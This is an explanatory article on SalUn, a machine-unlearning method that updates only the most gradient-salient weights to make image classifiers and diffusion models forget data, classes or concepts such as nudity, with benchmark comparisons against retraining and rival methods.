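# SalUn: machine unlearning that changes only the most salient weights

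## What machine unlearning is and how it is measured

SalUn (short for saliency unlearning) is a method for making a trained image model forget chosen pictures, a whole class of pictures, or a concept such as nudity, without retraining it from scratch. It changes only the weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) that matter most to the forgetting task, and freezes the rest. The method applies both to classifiers, which label images, and to diffusion models, which generate them. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), from Michigan State University, the University of Pennsylvania and IBM Research, posted *SalUn* as a preprint in October 2023 and presented it in 2024 as a spotlight paper at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference.

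Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had never been in its training set. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang first studied the problem in 2015, for simple statistical learners. Much of the interest since then comes from privacy law. *Unrolling SGD* (Thudi, Deza and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a user who revokes access to their data, as the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law allows. If a company has already trained a model on that person's photographs, deleting the files does not change the model's weights, and the model may still leak information about the photographs. Researchers have since applied unlearning to other problems, including poisoned training data, copyrighted artistic styles and harmful images.

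The training data to be forgotten is called the forget set, $D_f$, and the rest is the remaining set, $D_r$. In experiments on classifiers, the forget set is usually either every image of one class or a random sample from all the classes. The model should behave quite differently after unlearning in these two cases.

### The retrained model as the standard

The sure way to remove the influence of the forget set is to delete it and train a new model from scratch on the remaining set, because the forgotten images then play no part in producing the weights. Thudi and colleagues call this retrained model the undisputed baseline. They add that training involves chance, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. Strictly speaking, exact unlearning therefore has to produce the same *distribution* of models as retraining. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model, using less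 computation than retraining, and aims only for a similar result.

Researchers use approximate unlearning methods because retraining takes much more computing time. Fan and colleagues needed about 43 minutes to retrain ResNet-18, a modest image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Most of the approximate methods they tried took two or three minutes. For large image generators, retraining is hardly practical. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, report that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data filtered to remove explicit images took 150,000 GPU-hours. The model still produced some nudity, so for a broad concept, retraining is only as good a standard as the filter that finds the relevant images.

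The standard is also somewhat circular, as Thudi and colleagues point out, because measuring the distance to a retrained model requires having that model, and anyone who has it could use it instead of the unlearned one. Researchers therefore mostly test their methods on models small enough to retrain, and it is unclear how well the results carry over to large models.

### Four accuracy measures and the average gap

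Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, assembled the set of measures that the SalUn paper uses. (Jiancheng Liu and Sijia Liu worked on both papers.) Besides running time there are four:

- Unlearning accuracy is the share of forget-set images that the unlearned classifier gets wrong, or $1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{D_f}(\theta_u)$, where $\theta_u$ stands for the weights after unlearning.
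- Remaining accuracy is the share of the remaining set that it gets right.
- Test accuracy is the share of fresh images, from outside the training data, that it gets right. When the task is to forget a class, the test leaves that class out.
- Membership inference is a test that tries to tell whether an example was in the training data. The score is the share of the forget set that the test labels as *not* training data.

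To run the membership test, Jia and colleagues train a small predictor to tell remaining-set images from test images by the classifier's confidence, using equal numbers of each. They then apply the predictor to the forget set.

None of these scores has a fixed ideal value. The target is whatever the retrained model scores, and the average gap sums up how far a method lands from it:

$$\text{average gap} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} \left| m_k(\theta_u) - m_k(\theta_r) \right|$$

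Here $m_k$ is each of the four measures in turn, in percentage points, and $\theta_r$ is the retrained model. Zero is a perfect match.

A classifier that has forgotten an image may still classify it correctly. When Fan and colleagues removed a random 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and retrained, the new model still classified about 95% of the removed images correctly. Its unlearning accuracy, the share of removed images it misclassified, was therefore only 5.24%. The remaining set still holds thousands of cats and trucks, so the retrained model can recognize a removed cat as it would any other cat it was not trained on. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was nearly the same, at 94.26%. A method that drove unlearning accuracy to 100% here would have made the forgotten images stand out and left the model less like one that was never trained on them.

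The target error rate also depends on the difficulty of the data. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, the retrained model misclassified 36.40% of the forgotten images. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) removed a hundred images of one class and found that retrained models had error rates of 15.3% on celebrity faces and 19.3% on CIFAR-10.

When a whole class is to be forgotten instead, such as airplanes, the retrained model has seen no examples labeled "airplane" and never predicts that label, so its unlearning accuracy is 100%. For an image generator, unlearning accuracy is the share of generated images that do not show the forgotten class or concept, as determined by a separate classifier. It should also be close to 100%.

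The membership test is the weakest of the four measures. In the 10% experiment, it labelled only 12.88% of the forget set as unseen by the *retrained* model, although that model had seen none of it. This is presumably because a good classifier is almost as confident on new pictures as on those it was trained on. The average gap only compares the test's results for the unlearned and retrained models, so a poor test can still be of some use, but the choice of test matters. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) finds that the choice can change whether SalUn or a later method, SFR-on, comes out closer to the retrained model. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) keeps an average gap but uses a stronger test, which compares the model's confidence with that of four reference models trained without the forget set. It also warns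 that no collection of such tests can certify that nothing has leaked. The basic standard has held up, though, and *SUPREME* (2026), a framework for comparing image unlearning methods, still scores them by their difference from the retrained model.

### Earlier methods for classifiers

Fine-tuning, the simplest approach, continues training on only the remaining set, in the hope that the model will forget the data left out. Random labelling trains the model on the forget set with randomly chosen wrong labels.

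Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures the model's error. Gradient ascent does the reverse, adjusting the weights to increase the loss on the forget set. It remains a common part of unlearning methods, and *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a single step of the right size can achieve unlearning in some simple networks.

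Influence functions estimate how the weights would differ if the model had been trained without the forget set. The estimate uses the curvature of the loss around the current weights, and the method then shifts the weights by the estimated difference.

The last method, ℓ1-sparse unlearning, comes from Jia and colleagues. It is fine-tuning with a penalty on the total size of the weights:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L(\theta; D_r) + \gamma \lVert \theta \rVert_1$$

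The penalty, whose strength is $\gamma$, pushes unimportant weights towards zero. Jia and colleagues wanted this because they had derived a bound on the distance between a model after gradient ascent and the retrained model, and the bound shrinks as more weights are zero. In their experiments, fine-tuning an ordinary network to forget a CIFAR-10 class gave an unlearning accuracy of only 22.53%, against a target of 100%. Setting 95% of the weights to zero first raised it to 73.64%. SalUn also singles out some of the weights, but its saliency mask marks which ones may change and deletes none.

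Fan and colleagues ran all five methods on the random-forgetting task. The scores below are percentages for 10% forgetting, averaged over ten runs. The average gap for 50% forgetting is listed alongside them.

| Method | Unlearning accuracy | Remaining accuracy | Test accuracy | Membership inference | Average gap, 10% | Average gap, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 5.24 | 100.00 | 94.26 | 12.88 | 0 | 0 |
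| Fine-tuning | 0.63 | 99.88 | 94.06 | 2.70 | 3.78 | 6.79 |
| Random labelling | 7.61 | 99.67 | 92.83 | 37.36 | 7.15 | 6.65 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.69 | 99.50 | 94.01 | 1.70 | 4.12 | 7.15 |
| Influence functions | 1.07 | 99.20 | 93.20 | 2.67 | 4.06 | 5.36 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 4.19 | 97.74 | 91.59 | 9.84 | 2.26 | 5.72 |

Fine-tuning and gradient ascent barely forget anything, since both models still classify more than 99% of the forget set correctly. Their average gaps are respectable because good scores on the remaining and test images pull the average down. ℓ1-sparse unlearning comes closest to the target on the forget set but loses two to three points of accuracy elsewhere.

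Random labelling has the opposite problem. Its membership score is almost three times the retrained model's, so the forgotten images look less familiar than images the model never trained on. Golatkar and colleagues had already described this problem, which they call the Streisand effect. After random labelling, the model's confidence on the forgotten images clustered around chance level, and an attacker could use this to identify the images somebody had tried to hide. They also found that a model treated this way relearned the forgotten images very quickly, which suggests that most of the information was still in the weights.

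### Diffusion models and concept erasure

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. To train one, a developer takes a real image, adds a known amount of noise $\epsilon$, and has the model predict that noise from the noisy image $x_t$ and a prompt $c$, which may be a class name or a sentence. The step number $t$ sets how much noise there is. The training loss is the mean squared error of the prediction:

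$$\ell_{\text{MSE}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid c) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) gets this simple form by dropping the weights from a more complicated theoretical bound, which makes training emphasize the noisier and harder steps more.

At generation time the model predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and combines the two:

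$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) + w\,\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the difference the prompt makes. A guidance weight $w$ above 1 amplifies this difference, so the picture follows the prompt more closely.

Concept erasure is unlearning that stops an image generator from producing a subject, style or kind of content. Gandikota and colleagues treat it as a different problem from unlearning known examples, since a model may have learned nudity or a painter's style from a large and unknown part of its training data. Fan and colleagues disagree and regard it as a case of machine unlearning. The disagreement matters in practice because nobody can build the retrained model used for comparison without knowing which examples belong in the forget set.

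Gandikota and colleagues' own method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs no images at all, only the name of the concept. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model, $\theta^*$, and trains a second copy to match a new target whenever the prompt names the concept:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid c) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t) - \eta\,\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t \mid c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t)\right]$$

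This has the opposite sign to the guidance formula, which pushes the picture towards the prompt, so ESD trains the model to move away from the prompt with strength $\eta$.

The effect of ESD also depends on which weights it changes. Retraining only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt affects the image, removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and leaves other painters' styles mostly unchanged. Retraining the other layers removes a concept more globally, which suits nudity because it can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

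*Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) works directly on the cross-attention layers, which compute attention maps recording how strongly each word affects each part of the picture. The method trains the model to shrink the maps for the concept's words until they have little effect. This can take as few as 35 training steps, or about 30 seconds.

An unlearning method can always remove a concept by ruining the model's ability to generate images, so a second score has to measure how well the model generates everything it should retain. The usual score is Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). It measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from a set of reference images, and lower is better. Fan and colleagues compute it on the classes and prompts the model was not supposed to forget.

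### Two faults in the earlier methods

Fan and colleagues designed SalUn in response to two faults in earlier methods. The first is instability, meaning that a method that works for one amount of forgotten data may not work for another. In the table above, four of the five average gaps grow when the forget set rises from 10% to 50% of the training data. Random labelling, already the worst at 10%, improves slightly. "Instability" may not be the right word for fine-tuning and gradient ascent, because their scores on the forget set hardly change between the two experiments. Their gaps widen because the retrained model's score changes when it has only half the training data to learn from. ℓ1-sparse unlearning is a clearer case. Its unlearning accuracy falls from 4.19% to 1.44% while the target rises to 7.91%, and its results begin to vary widely from run to run.

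Unlearning results also depend on a method's settings. When Fan and colleagues tried different settings for the influence-function method while forgetting the same 10% of CIFAR-10, its unlearning accuracy varied widely. A comparison between papers suggests that gradient ascent is just as sensitive. When Jia and colleagues used it to make ResNet-18 forget one CIFAR-10 class, the model kept 92.60% accuracy on the remaining set. In Fan and colleagues' version of the same experiment, it kept 38.92%. Both groups tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step), and different choices of that rate probably explain most of the difference.

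The second fault is that methods built for classifiers do not carry over to diffusion models. Fan and colleagues tried four of them on a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, with "airplane" as the class to forget. Gradient ascent and random labelling forgot too much, spoiling the pictures of cars, birds and horses as well. Fine-tuning and ℓ1-sparse unlearning forgot too little and still produced airplanes. The evidence is a small grid of sample images without scores, but the failures are large enough to see. The retrained model, which took 80,000 training iterations, avoided both errors. It drew unrelated things when given the prompt "airplane", and its other classes stayed intact.

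## How SalUn chooses and changes weights in image classifiers

SalUn uses random labelling but allows only half of the weights to change. Fan and colleagues select that half by measuring how strongly the model's loss on the forget set depends on each weight.

### Choosing the weights

SalUn's method for choosing weights comes from input saliency maps, which researchers use to explain a classifier's predictions. To make a map, they compute the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Pixels with large gradients stand out on the map. SalUn instead computes the gradient of the loss on the forget set with respect to each weight.

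This "forgetting loss", $\ell_f$, is the ordinary training loss of a classifier, called cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives the label a lower probability. SalUn computes it on the forget set with the *correct* labels, so it is the same loss that gradient ascent tries to increase. The saliency mask is then

$$M = \mathbb{1}\left(\left|\nabla_\theta\, \ell_f(\theta; D_f)\right|_{\theta=\theta_o} \ge \tau\right)$$

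Here $\theta_o$ are the original weights and $\tau$ is a threshold. The mask has a 1 for each weight whose gradient has an absolute value of at least $\tau$, and a 0 for every other weight. A 1 means the weight may change.

Fan and colleagues describe the default threshold as the median of the gradient vector, but they must mean the median of the absolute values, which is how *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) describes SalUn's mask. Gradients can be positive or negative, so their plain median would be close to zero and almost every weight would pass. With the median of the absolute values, half of the weights pass (a sparsity of 50%), however small the gradients are. This is useful because a well-trained classifier has very little loss left on its training images, so its gradients on them are small.

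A gradient only describes the effect of a very small change, though, and SalUn computes the mask once, before ten passes through the data that may change the weights a lot. The formula also ignores the remaining set, so a weight can enter the mask even if it matters just as much for classifying the images in that set.

Fan and colleagues argue for changing only some of the weights because neural networks are to some extent modular. If different parts of a network do different jobs, it should be possible to update one part and leave the others intact. ℓ1-sparse unlearning exploits a similar property, but they object that it is hard to find a good pattern of zeros for a large model such as a diffusion model, and that the resulting sparse model may perform worse. Freezing weights avoids both problems. However, SalUn still leaves half of the network free to change, which is more than five million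 of the roughly 11 million weights in ResNet-18.

### Training the chosen weights

Write $\Delta\theta$ for the changes that training makes. The unlearned model is

$$\theta_u = M \odot (\theta_o + \Delta\theta) + (1 - M) \odot \theta_o$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. This simplifies to $\theta_u = \theta_o + M \odot \Delta\theta$. In practice, the program multiplies each training gradient by the mask before it updates the weights.

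The changes come from minimizing a loss with two terms:

$$L(\theta_u) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f,\; y'\neq y}\left[\ell_{\text{CE}}(\theta_u; x, y')\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\left[\ell_{\text{CE}}(\theta_u; x, y)\right]$$

The first term trains the model to give each forget-set image $x$ a randomly chosen label $y'$ other than its true label $y$. The second is ordinary training on the remaining set with correct labels, and $\alpha$ sets how much it counts. (The version for diffusion models replaces wrong labels with mismatched prompts.)

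The two terms conflict when the forget set is a random sample. The first trains the model to misclassify every cat image in the forget set, while the second trains it to keep recognizing other cats. Fully minimizing the first term would raise the error rate on the forget set far above the retrained model's. SalUn relies on the second term, the mask, and the short training run to prevent this.

In an invented network with four weights, the gradients of the forgetting loss have sizes 0.08, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30. The threshold is their median, 0.05, which is halfway between 0.02 and 0.08, so SalUn selects the first and last weights. The training gradients come from the two-term loss above, and the step size is 0.1.

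| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.50 | -0.20 | 1.10 | 0.30 |
| Forgetting gradient | 0.08 | -0.01 | 0.02 | -0.30 |
| Mask | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Training gradient | 0.40 | 0.20 | -0.10 | -0.50 |
| After one step of random labelling | 0.46 | -0.22 | 1.11 | 0.35 |
| After one step of SalUn | 0.46 | -0.20 | 1.10 | 0.35 |

The third weight is the largest of the four, but SalUn freezes it because the forgetting loss hardly depends on it. The second weight stays frozen too, although training on the wrong labels would have moved it. SalUn has to remove the gradients' signs before taking the median, because the median of the signed gradients in this example is 0.005, and all four weights would pass that threshold.

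### Results on CIFAR-10

Fan and colleagues tested SalUn on the random-forgetting task from the previous section, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. When the model had to forget 10% of the training images, SalUn's average gap was 1.15, compared with 2.26 for ℓ1-sparse unlearning, the best of the rival methods, and 7.15 for random labelling. SalUn took 2.66 minutes, while retraining took 43.29.

The mask does not save time, since random labelling alone took 2.64 minutes. Fine-tuning, which uses only the remaining set, got faster when the forget set grew to 50%, but random labelling did not. Random labelling must therefore have trained on the remaining set too, as SalUn does, so comparing the two is a fairly direct test of the mask.

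The table below splits each average gap into its four parts. All numbers are distances from the retrained model, in percentage points. "SalUn-soft" is a variant without a fixed mask.

| Method | Amount forgotten | Unlearning accuracy | Remaining accuracy | Test accuracy | Membership inference | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labelling | 10% | 2.37 | 0.33 | 1.43 | 24.47 | 7.15 |
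| SalUn | 10% | 2.39 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 1.51 | 1.15 |
| SalUn-soft | 10% | 1.06 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 6.61 | 2.19 |
| Random labelling | 50% | 3.11 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 22.66 | 6.65 |
| SalUn | 50% | 0.16 | 5.72 | 2.43 | 2.30 | 2.65 |
| SalUn-soft | 50% | 4.49 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 12.21 | 4.30 |

When 10% of the training data is forgotten, about 96% of SalUn's gain over random labelling comes from membership inference, the weakest of the four measures, where the gap falls from 24.47 to 1.51. The mask therefore removes most of the Streisand effect. Both methods miss the target for unlearning accuracy by the same amount, random labelling by misclassifying too many of the forgotten images and SalUn by misclassifying too few (2.85%).

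At 50% forgetting, SalUn still has the smallest average gap, 2.65. Boundary expanding, which shifts the classifier's decision boundary, is now second with 3.72. Fan and colleagues present SalUn's result as evidence of stability, and its gap does grow less in absolute terms than that of ℓ1-sparse unlearning. But SalUn's gap more than doubles, while boundary expanding's grows by only about a third.

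The abstract of the SalUn paper mentions "a 0.2% gap compared to exact unlearning" on CIFAR-10. This appears to be the unlearning-accuracy gap of 0.16 at 50% forgetting, rounded up, which is the best of SalUn's four scores in that experiment. The model's accuracy on the remaining set fell to 94.28%, 5.72 points below the retrained model, and its test accuracy was 2.43 points below. As a summary of SalUn's performance, the 0.2% figure gives much too good an impression.

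### How much the mask contributes

SalUn's mask can also be attached to other unlearning methods. Fan and colleagues tried it on four of them and compared the average gaps with and without it:

| Method | 10%, no mask | 10%, with mask | 50%, no mask | 50%, with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 3.78 | 2.21 | 6.79 | 3.29 |
| Random labelling | 7.15 | 0.78 | 6.66 | 1.97 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.12 | 3.64 | 7.15 | 7.10 |
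| Influence functions | 4.06 | 3.54 | 5.36 | 4.85 |

The mask helps in every case, but it improves gradient ascent and influence functions only a little. It also makes the results of influence functions less sensitive to the method's settings. Random labelling improves by far the most, so Fan and colleagues built SalUn on it.

Random labelling with the mask is SalUn, so its gaps here should match the 1.15 and 2.65 in the main results, but they are lower, at 0.78 and 1.97. The paper went through several versions, and the two sets of numbers probably come from different runs. The ablation's unlearning-accuracy gap at 50% is 0.37, so the 0.2% in the abstract does not match these runs either. The direction of the result is the same in both sets, but differences of half a point between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

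Gradient ascent at 10% also gave an odd result. Without the mask, it barely forgot anything. With the mask, it misclassified 4.58% of the forget set, and its accuracy on the remaining set dropped to 95.69%. Other things being equal, freezing half of the weights should change the model's behavior less, but the masked version lost more accuracy on both sets. The likely explanation is again a different learning rate, which would mean the comparison mixes the effects of the mask and of tuning.

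The ablation doesn't show whether it matters *which* weights SalUn freezes, or only that it freezes half of them. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* using random masks of the same size. They found that a forgotten class was equally recoverable with SalUn's mask and with a random one.

Freezing no weights gives plain random labelling, with its large membership gap, while freezing all of them returns the original model, which has forgotten nothing. The best sparsity lies somewhere between and probably varies with the network and the forget set. Fan and colleagues found a median threshold effective enough in practice and use 50% sparsity unless they state otherwise.

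### Other datasets and networks

SalUn matches the retrained model less closely on datasets harder than CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, its average gap from the retrained model was 6.10, still much smaller than the 15.46 for ℓ1-sparse unlearning.

The mask's effect is clearer on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of small photographs in a hundred classes. At 10% forgetting, the retrained model misclassified 26.47% of the forget set. Random labelling far overshot this, at 55.03%, while SalUn came within about a point, at 27.53%. So the mask can correct the amount of forgetting as well as the membership score, although its effect on the amount of forgetting is barely visible on CIFAR-10. The average gap was 7.54 for SalUn, 12.68 for ℓ1-sparse unlearning and 20.20 for random labelling. SalUn's weak points were a membership gap of almost 20 points and a test accuracy 6.34 points below the retrained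 model's.

Random labelling already works well on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, leaving less for the mask to improve. With half the data forgotten, the average gap was 0.93 for SalUn and 1.26 for random labelling.

SalUn's results also depend on the network. With Swin-T, a small vision transformer, SalUn had the lowest average gap (7.21) at 50% forgetting on CIFAR-10. However, it classified only 76.25% of the remaining set correctly, compared with 100% for the retrained model, while its test accuracy was slightly higher than the retrained model's. It seems that the unlearned network could still recognize new images but had lost much of its fit to the training images it was supposed to keep. This is hard to see from the average gap, because three good scores offset one very poor one.

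### Forgetting a whole class

When the task is to forget one CIFAR-10 class, SalUn and ℓ1-sparse unlearning tie with an average gap of 0.56 in the final version of the paper. In an earlier version, SalUn's gap was 2.54 because the model still recognized almost 8% of the images from the class it should have forgotten.

Another part of that 2.54 came from SalUn's higher test accuracy on the other nine classes, which was 94.80% compared with the retrained model's 92.47%. The average gap counts this 2.33-point difference against SalUn, although most users would be glad of the extra accuracy. That makes sense if the aim is to imitate retraining exactly, but less sense if the aim is a good classifier that no longer recognizes airplanes.

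Random labels may also be the wrong target for this task. A model that has never seen an airplane would probably classify many airplanes as birds or ships and few as frogs, but random labelling trains the model to spread them evenly over all the other classes. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Illinois, argues that existing methods for forgetting a class account only for the probability of the forgotten class and neglect how the model divides the rest. The thesis presents a membership test that exploits this neglect and can detect images from the forgotten class. It also proposes training the model towards a distribution that favors the remaining classes most similar to the forgotten one.

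### A soft threshold

SalUn's mask is a hard threshold, where a weight is either free or frozen. Fan and colleagues also tried a soft version, which drops the mask and adds a penalty on the total change in the weights:

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta) + \beta \lVert \theta - \theta_o \rVert_1$$

The penalty resembles the one in ℓ1-sparse unlearning, but it pulls each weight towards its original value instead of zero. After every ordinary training step, the algorithm moves each weight back towards its original value by a fixed amount, $\lambda\beta$, where $\lambda$ is the step size. A weight that is less than this amount away returns exactly to its original value.

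In the four-weight example, an ordinary step changes the weights by -0.04, -0.02, +0.01 and +0.05. If $\lambda\beta$ is 0.03, the changes shrink to -0.01, 0, 0 and +0.02, so the same two weights move as before. The hard mask selects weights before training starts, based on their gradients on the correct labels. The soft version selects them during training, based on how far the two-term loss pushes them, so its selection can change from step to step. Fan and colleagues got the best results by starting with a strong penalty and steadily reducing it to allow more change later.

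On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the soft version did worse than the hard mask, with average gaps from the retrained model of 2.19 at 10% forgetting and 4.30 at 50%. Most of the difference was in membership inference. Fan and colleagues suspect that unlearning benefits from strict sparsity, which the soft version may not enforce. Their results with VGG-16, an older type of image classifier, suggest that this explanation doesn't hold generally. The soft version of VGG-16 unlearning was closer to the retrained model for all five amounts of forgotten data they tried, with a gap of 0.94 against 1.29 at 10%, and 1.94 against 2.54 at 50%. The soft version also has an extra setting, $\beta$, so the better choice may depend on the network and on how well the user tunes $\beta$. A later classifier method, *WSS-CL* (2025), softens the mask differently, using a smooth S-shaped function of each gradient's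 size instead of a sharp cut-off.

### Later comparisons

More recent methods have changed both SalUn's wrong labels and its mask. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny replaces the random labels in a method called AMUN (adversarial machine unlearning), and also combines it with SalUn's mask. For each image in the forget set, AMUN finds an adversarial example, a slightly altered copy that the model misclassifies, and trains the model on it. This lowers the model's confidence in the original image. Because the copy is close to the original, the decision boundary moves only near them, and test accuracy falls only a little. After AMUN had unlearned a random 10% of CIFAR-10, strong membership tests did no better than guessing. AMUN can also work without the remaining set, which SalUn's loss requires. This helps companies that no longer have all their training data.

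*Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) keeps SalUn's experimental setup and compares a new saliency method with nine earlier ones, including SalUn, on the 10% CIFAR-10 task. SalUn was the best of the nine, with an average gap of 1.21 over five runs. This is close to the original main result of 1.15, which therefore seems more reliable than the 0.78 from the ablation. The new method reached 1.10 and beat SalUn in all five runs (p = 0.034), so the improvement is probably real, but it is about a tenth of a percentage point.

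## Erasing concepts from diffusion models

SalUn selects weights for image generators as it does for classifiers, except that the forgetting loss is the model's ordinary noise-prediction error on the forget set. The training loss changes more, because prompts replace labels. SalUn trains the generator to respond to "airplane" as if the user had asked for something else.

### The training loss

Fan and colleagues minimize

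$$L(\theta_u) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim D_f,\; t,\,\epsilon,\; c'\neq c}\left[\lVert \epsilon_{\theta_u}(x_t \mid c') - \epsilon_{\theta_u}(x_t \mid c) \rVert_2^2\right] + \beta\, \ell_{\text{MSE}}(\theta_u; D_r)$$

To compute the first term, the program takes an image $x$ from the forget set, adds noise to it, and has the model predict that noise twice, once with the image's own prompt $c$, such as "airplane", and once with a different prompt $c'$, such as "bird". The term is the squared difference between the two predictions. If it reaches zero, the model predicts the same noise for that noisy image whether the prompt is "airplane" or "bird".

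The second term is ordinary diffusion training on the remaining set, weighted by $\beta$. It also keeps "bird" tied to pictures of birds. Without it, training could make the first term vanish by making "bird" mean airplane, because both predictions in that term come from the model being trained. ESD, the rival method from the first section, avoids this problem by taking its target from a frozen copy of the original model.

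### Removing nudity from Stable Diffusion

The main practical test was removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open text-to-image model. Nobody has a complete list of the nude pictures in its training data, so Fan and colleagues used the model to generate a forget set of 800 images from the prompt "a photo of a nude person". For the remaining set, they generated another 800 from "a photo of a person wearing clothes".

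SalUn computed the mask from the nude prompt, froze half of the weights, and trained the other half for five epochs (passes through the data) with $\beta$ at 0.5. The clothed prompt served as $c'$, so the model, given a noisy picture of a nude person and the nude prompt, learned to predict the noise as if the prompt had asked for clothes.

This setup doesn't need any of the original training data, but its remaining set is only 800 pictures of clothed people, so the loss doesn't directly protect the model's ability to draw other subjects, such as kitchens or dogs.

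Fan and colleagues tested the resulting model on I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images even when they don't describe such images. One example is "a woman enraged, part by Jenny Saville, part by Rembrandt". They counted the nude images with NudeNet, a program that detects exposed body parts. SalUn produced the fewest in every category. ESD came second, and trailed SalUn most in the categories for male and female breasts. Training on one blunt prompt had therefore changed how the model responded to many others.

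Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, found that NudeNet often flags censored or non-explicit pictures, and used a vision-language model instead. These false alarms probably affect all the methods, so they make the counts less reliable but may not change the ranking.

### Erasing a single class

On CIFAR-10, Fan and colleagues could compare SalUn with a retrained model. SalUn took 1,000 training iterations, against 80,000 for retraining. SalUn, ESD and the retrained model all reached 100% unlearning accuracy, but they differed in the image quality of the other classes. SalUn's FID was 11.21, close to the retrained model's 11.69, while ESD's was worse, at 17.37. Fan and colleagues suspect that ESD's perfect unlearning score is partly due to its poor image quality, since a classifier won't recognize an airplane in a badly degraded image.

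SalUn then tests erasing each of the ten Imagenette classes from Stable Diffusion. The classes are easily distinguished objects such as churches, parachutes and golf balls. This test has no retrained model for comparison.

| Method | Average unlearning accuracy | Lowest class | Average FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 99.82% | 98.80% | 1.22 |
| ESD | 99.40% | 96.80% | 1.49 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 42.54% | 15.40% | 1.30 |

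Forget-Me-Not mostly failed, although it did erase cassette players (93.80%). SalUn and ESD are too close to the ceiling for their unlearning accuracies to separate them. SalUn had the better average FID, but ESD's was lower for four of the ten classes. (FID depends on the reference images and on how many there are, so these values near 1 aren't comparable with the CIFAR-10 ones.)

Fan and colleagues call the saliency mask "key" to making unlearning work for image generation. Their evidence is a set of sample images for one erased class, "airplane". When they replaced SalUn's mask with a random one, the prompt "airplane" produced noisy images, and images of several other classes got worse. The noise does suggest too much forgetting, because the retrained model produced clear pictures of unrelated things. But a few images without scores, for one erased class, are weak evidence for a central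 claim, especially since Habbati and colleagues found that SalUn's mask had no advantage over random masks when a classifier forgot a class.

There is better evidence that the *number* of frozen weights matters. With only 10% frozen, the model forgot airplanes but its images got worse, while with 90% frozen it still generated airplanes. Fan and colleagues measured unlearning accuracy and FID at several levels in between and found the same trade-off.

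### UnlearnCanvas: 60 styles and 20 objects

These first tests covered nudity and a few objects, but no artistic styles. *UnlearnCanvas* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a much broader benchmark. Four of SalUn's six authors also worked on it, so it isn't a fully independent test of the method.

Artistic style is hard to score automatically. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on WikiArt, a collection of real paintings, and it recognized the intended style in only 56.7% of the images from a Stable Diffusion model trained on the same collection. So for UnlearnCanvas they collected 20 photographs for each of 20 kinds of object and used a commercial photo editor to render every photograph in 60 styles. These styles are consistent enough for a classifier to recognize them in generated images with 98% accuracy.

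The test begins with a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained further on this dataset. An unlearning method erases one style or one object from the model, and classifiers then label the images the model produces. Besides unlearning accuracy, two scores measure what the model keeps. If the target is Van Gogh's style, one score is the share of images in other styles that the classifier still labels correctly, and the other is the same share for objects.

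Zhang and colleagues compared nine methods, six of which appear below. Ablating Concepts redirects the target to a more general concept. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) rewrites cross-attention weights with a formula instead of training them gradually. EraseDiff treats forgetting and retention as two nested optimization problems. All scores except FID are percentages, averaged over the erased targets.

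| Method | Object erased: unlearning accuracy | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Style erased: unlearning accuracy | Other styles kept | Objects kept | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 86.91 | 96.35 | 99.59 | 86.26 | 90.39 | 95.08 | 61.05 |
| ESD | 92.15 | 55.78 | 44.23 | 98.58 | 80.97 | 93.96 | 65.55 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 45.64 | 90.63 | 73.46 | 88.48 | 56.77 | 46.60 | 131.37 |
| Ablating Concepts | 46.67 | 90.11 | 81.97 | 60.82 | 96.01 | 92.70 | 54.21 |
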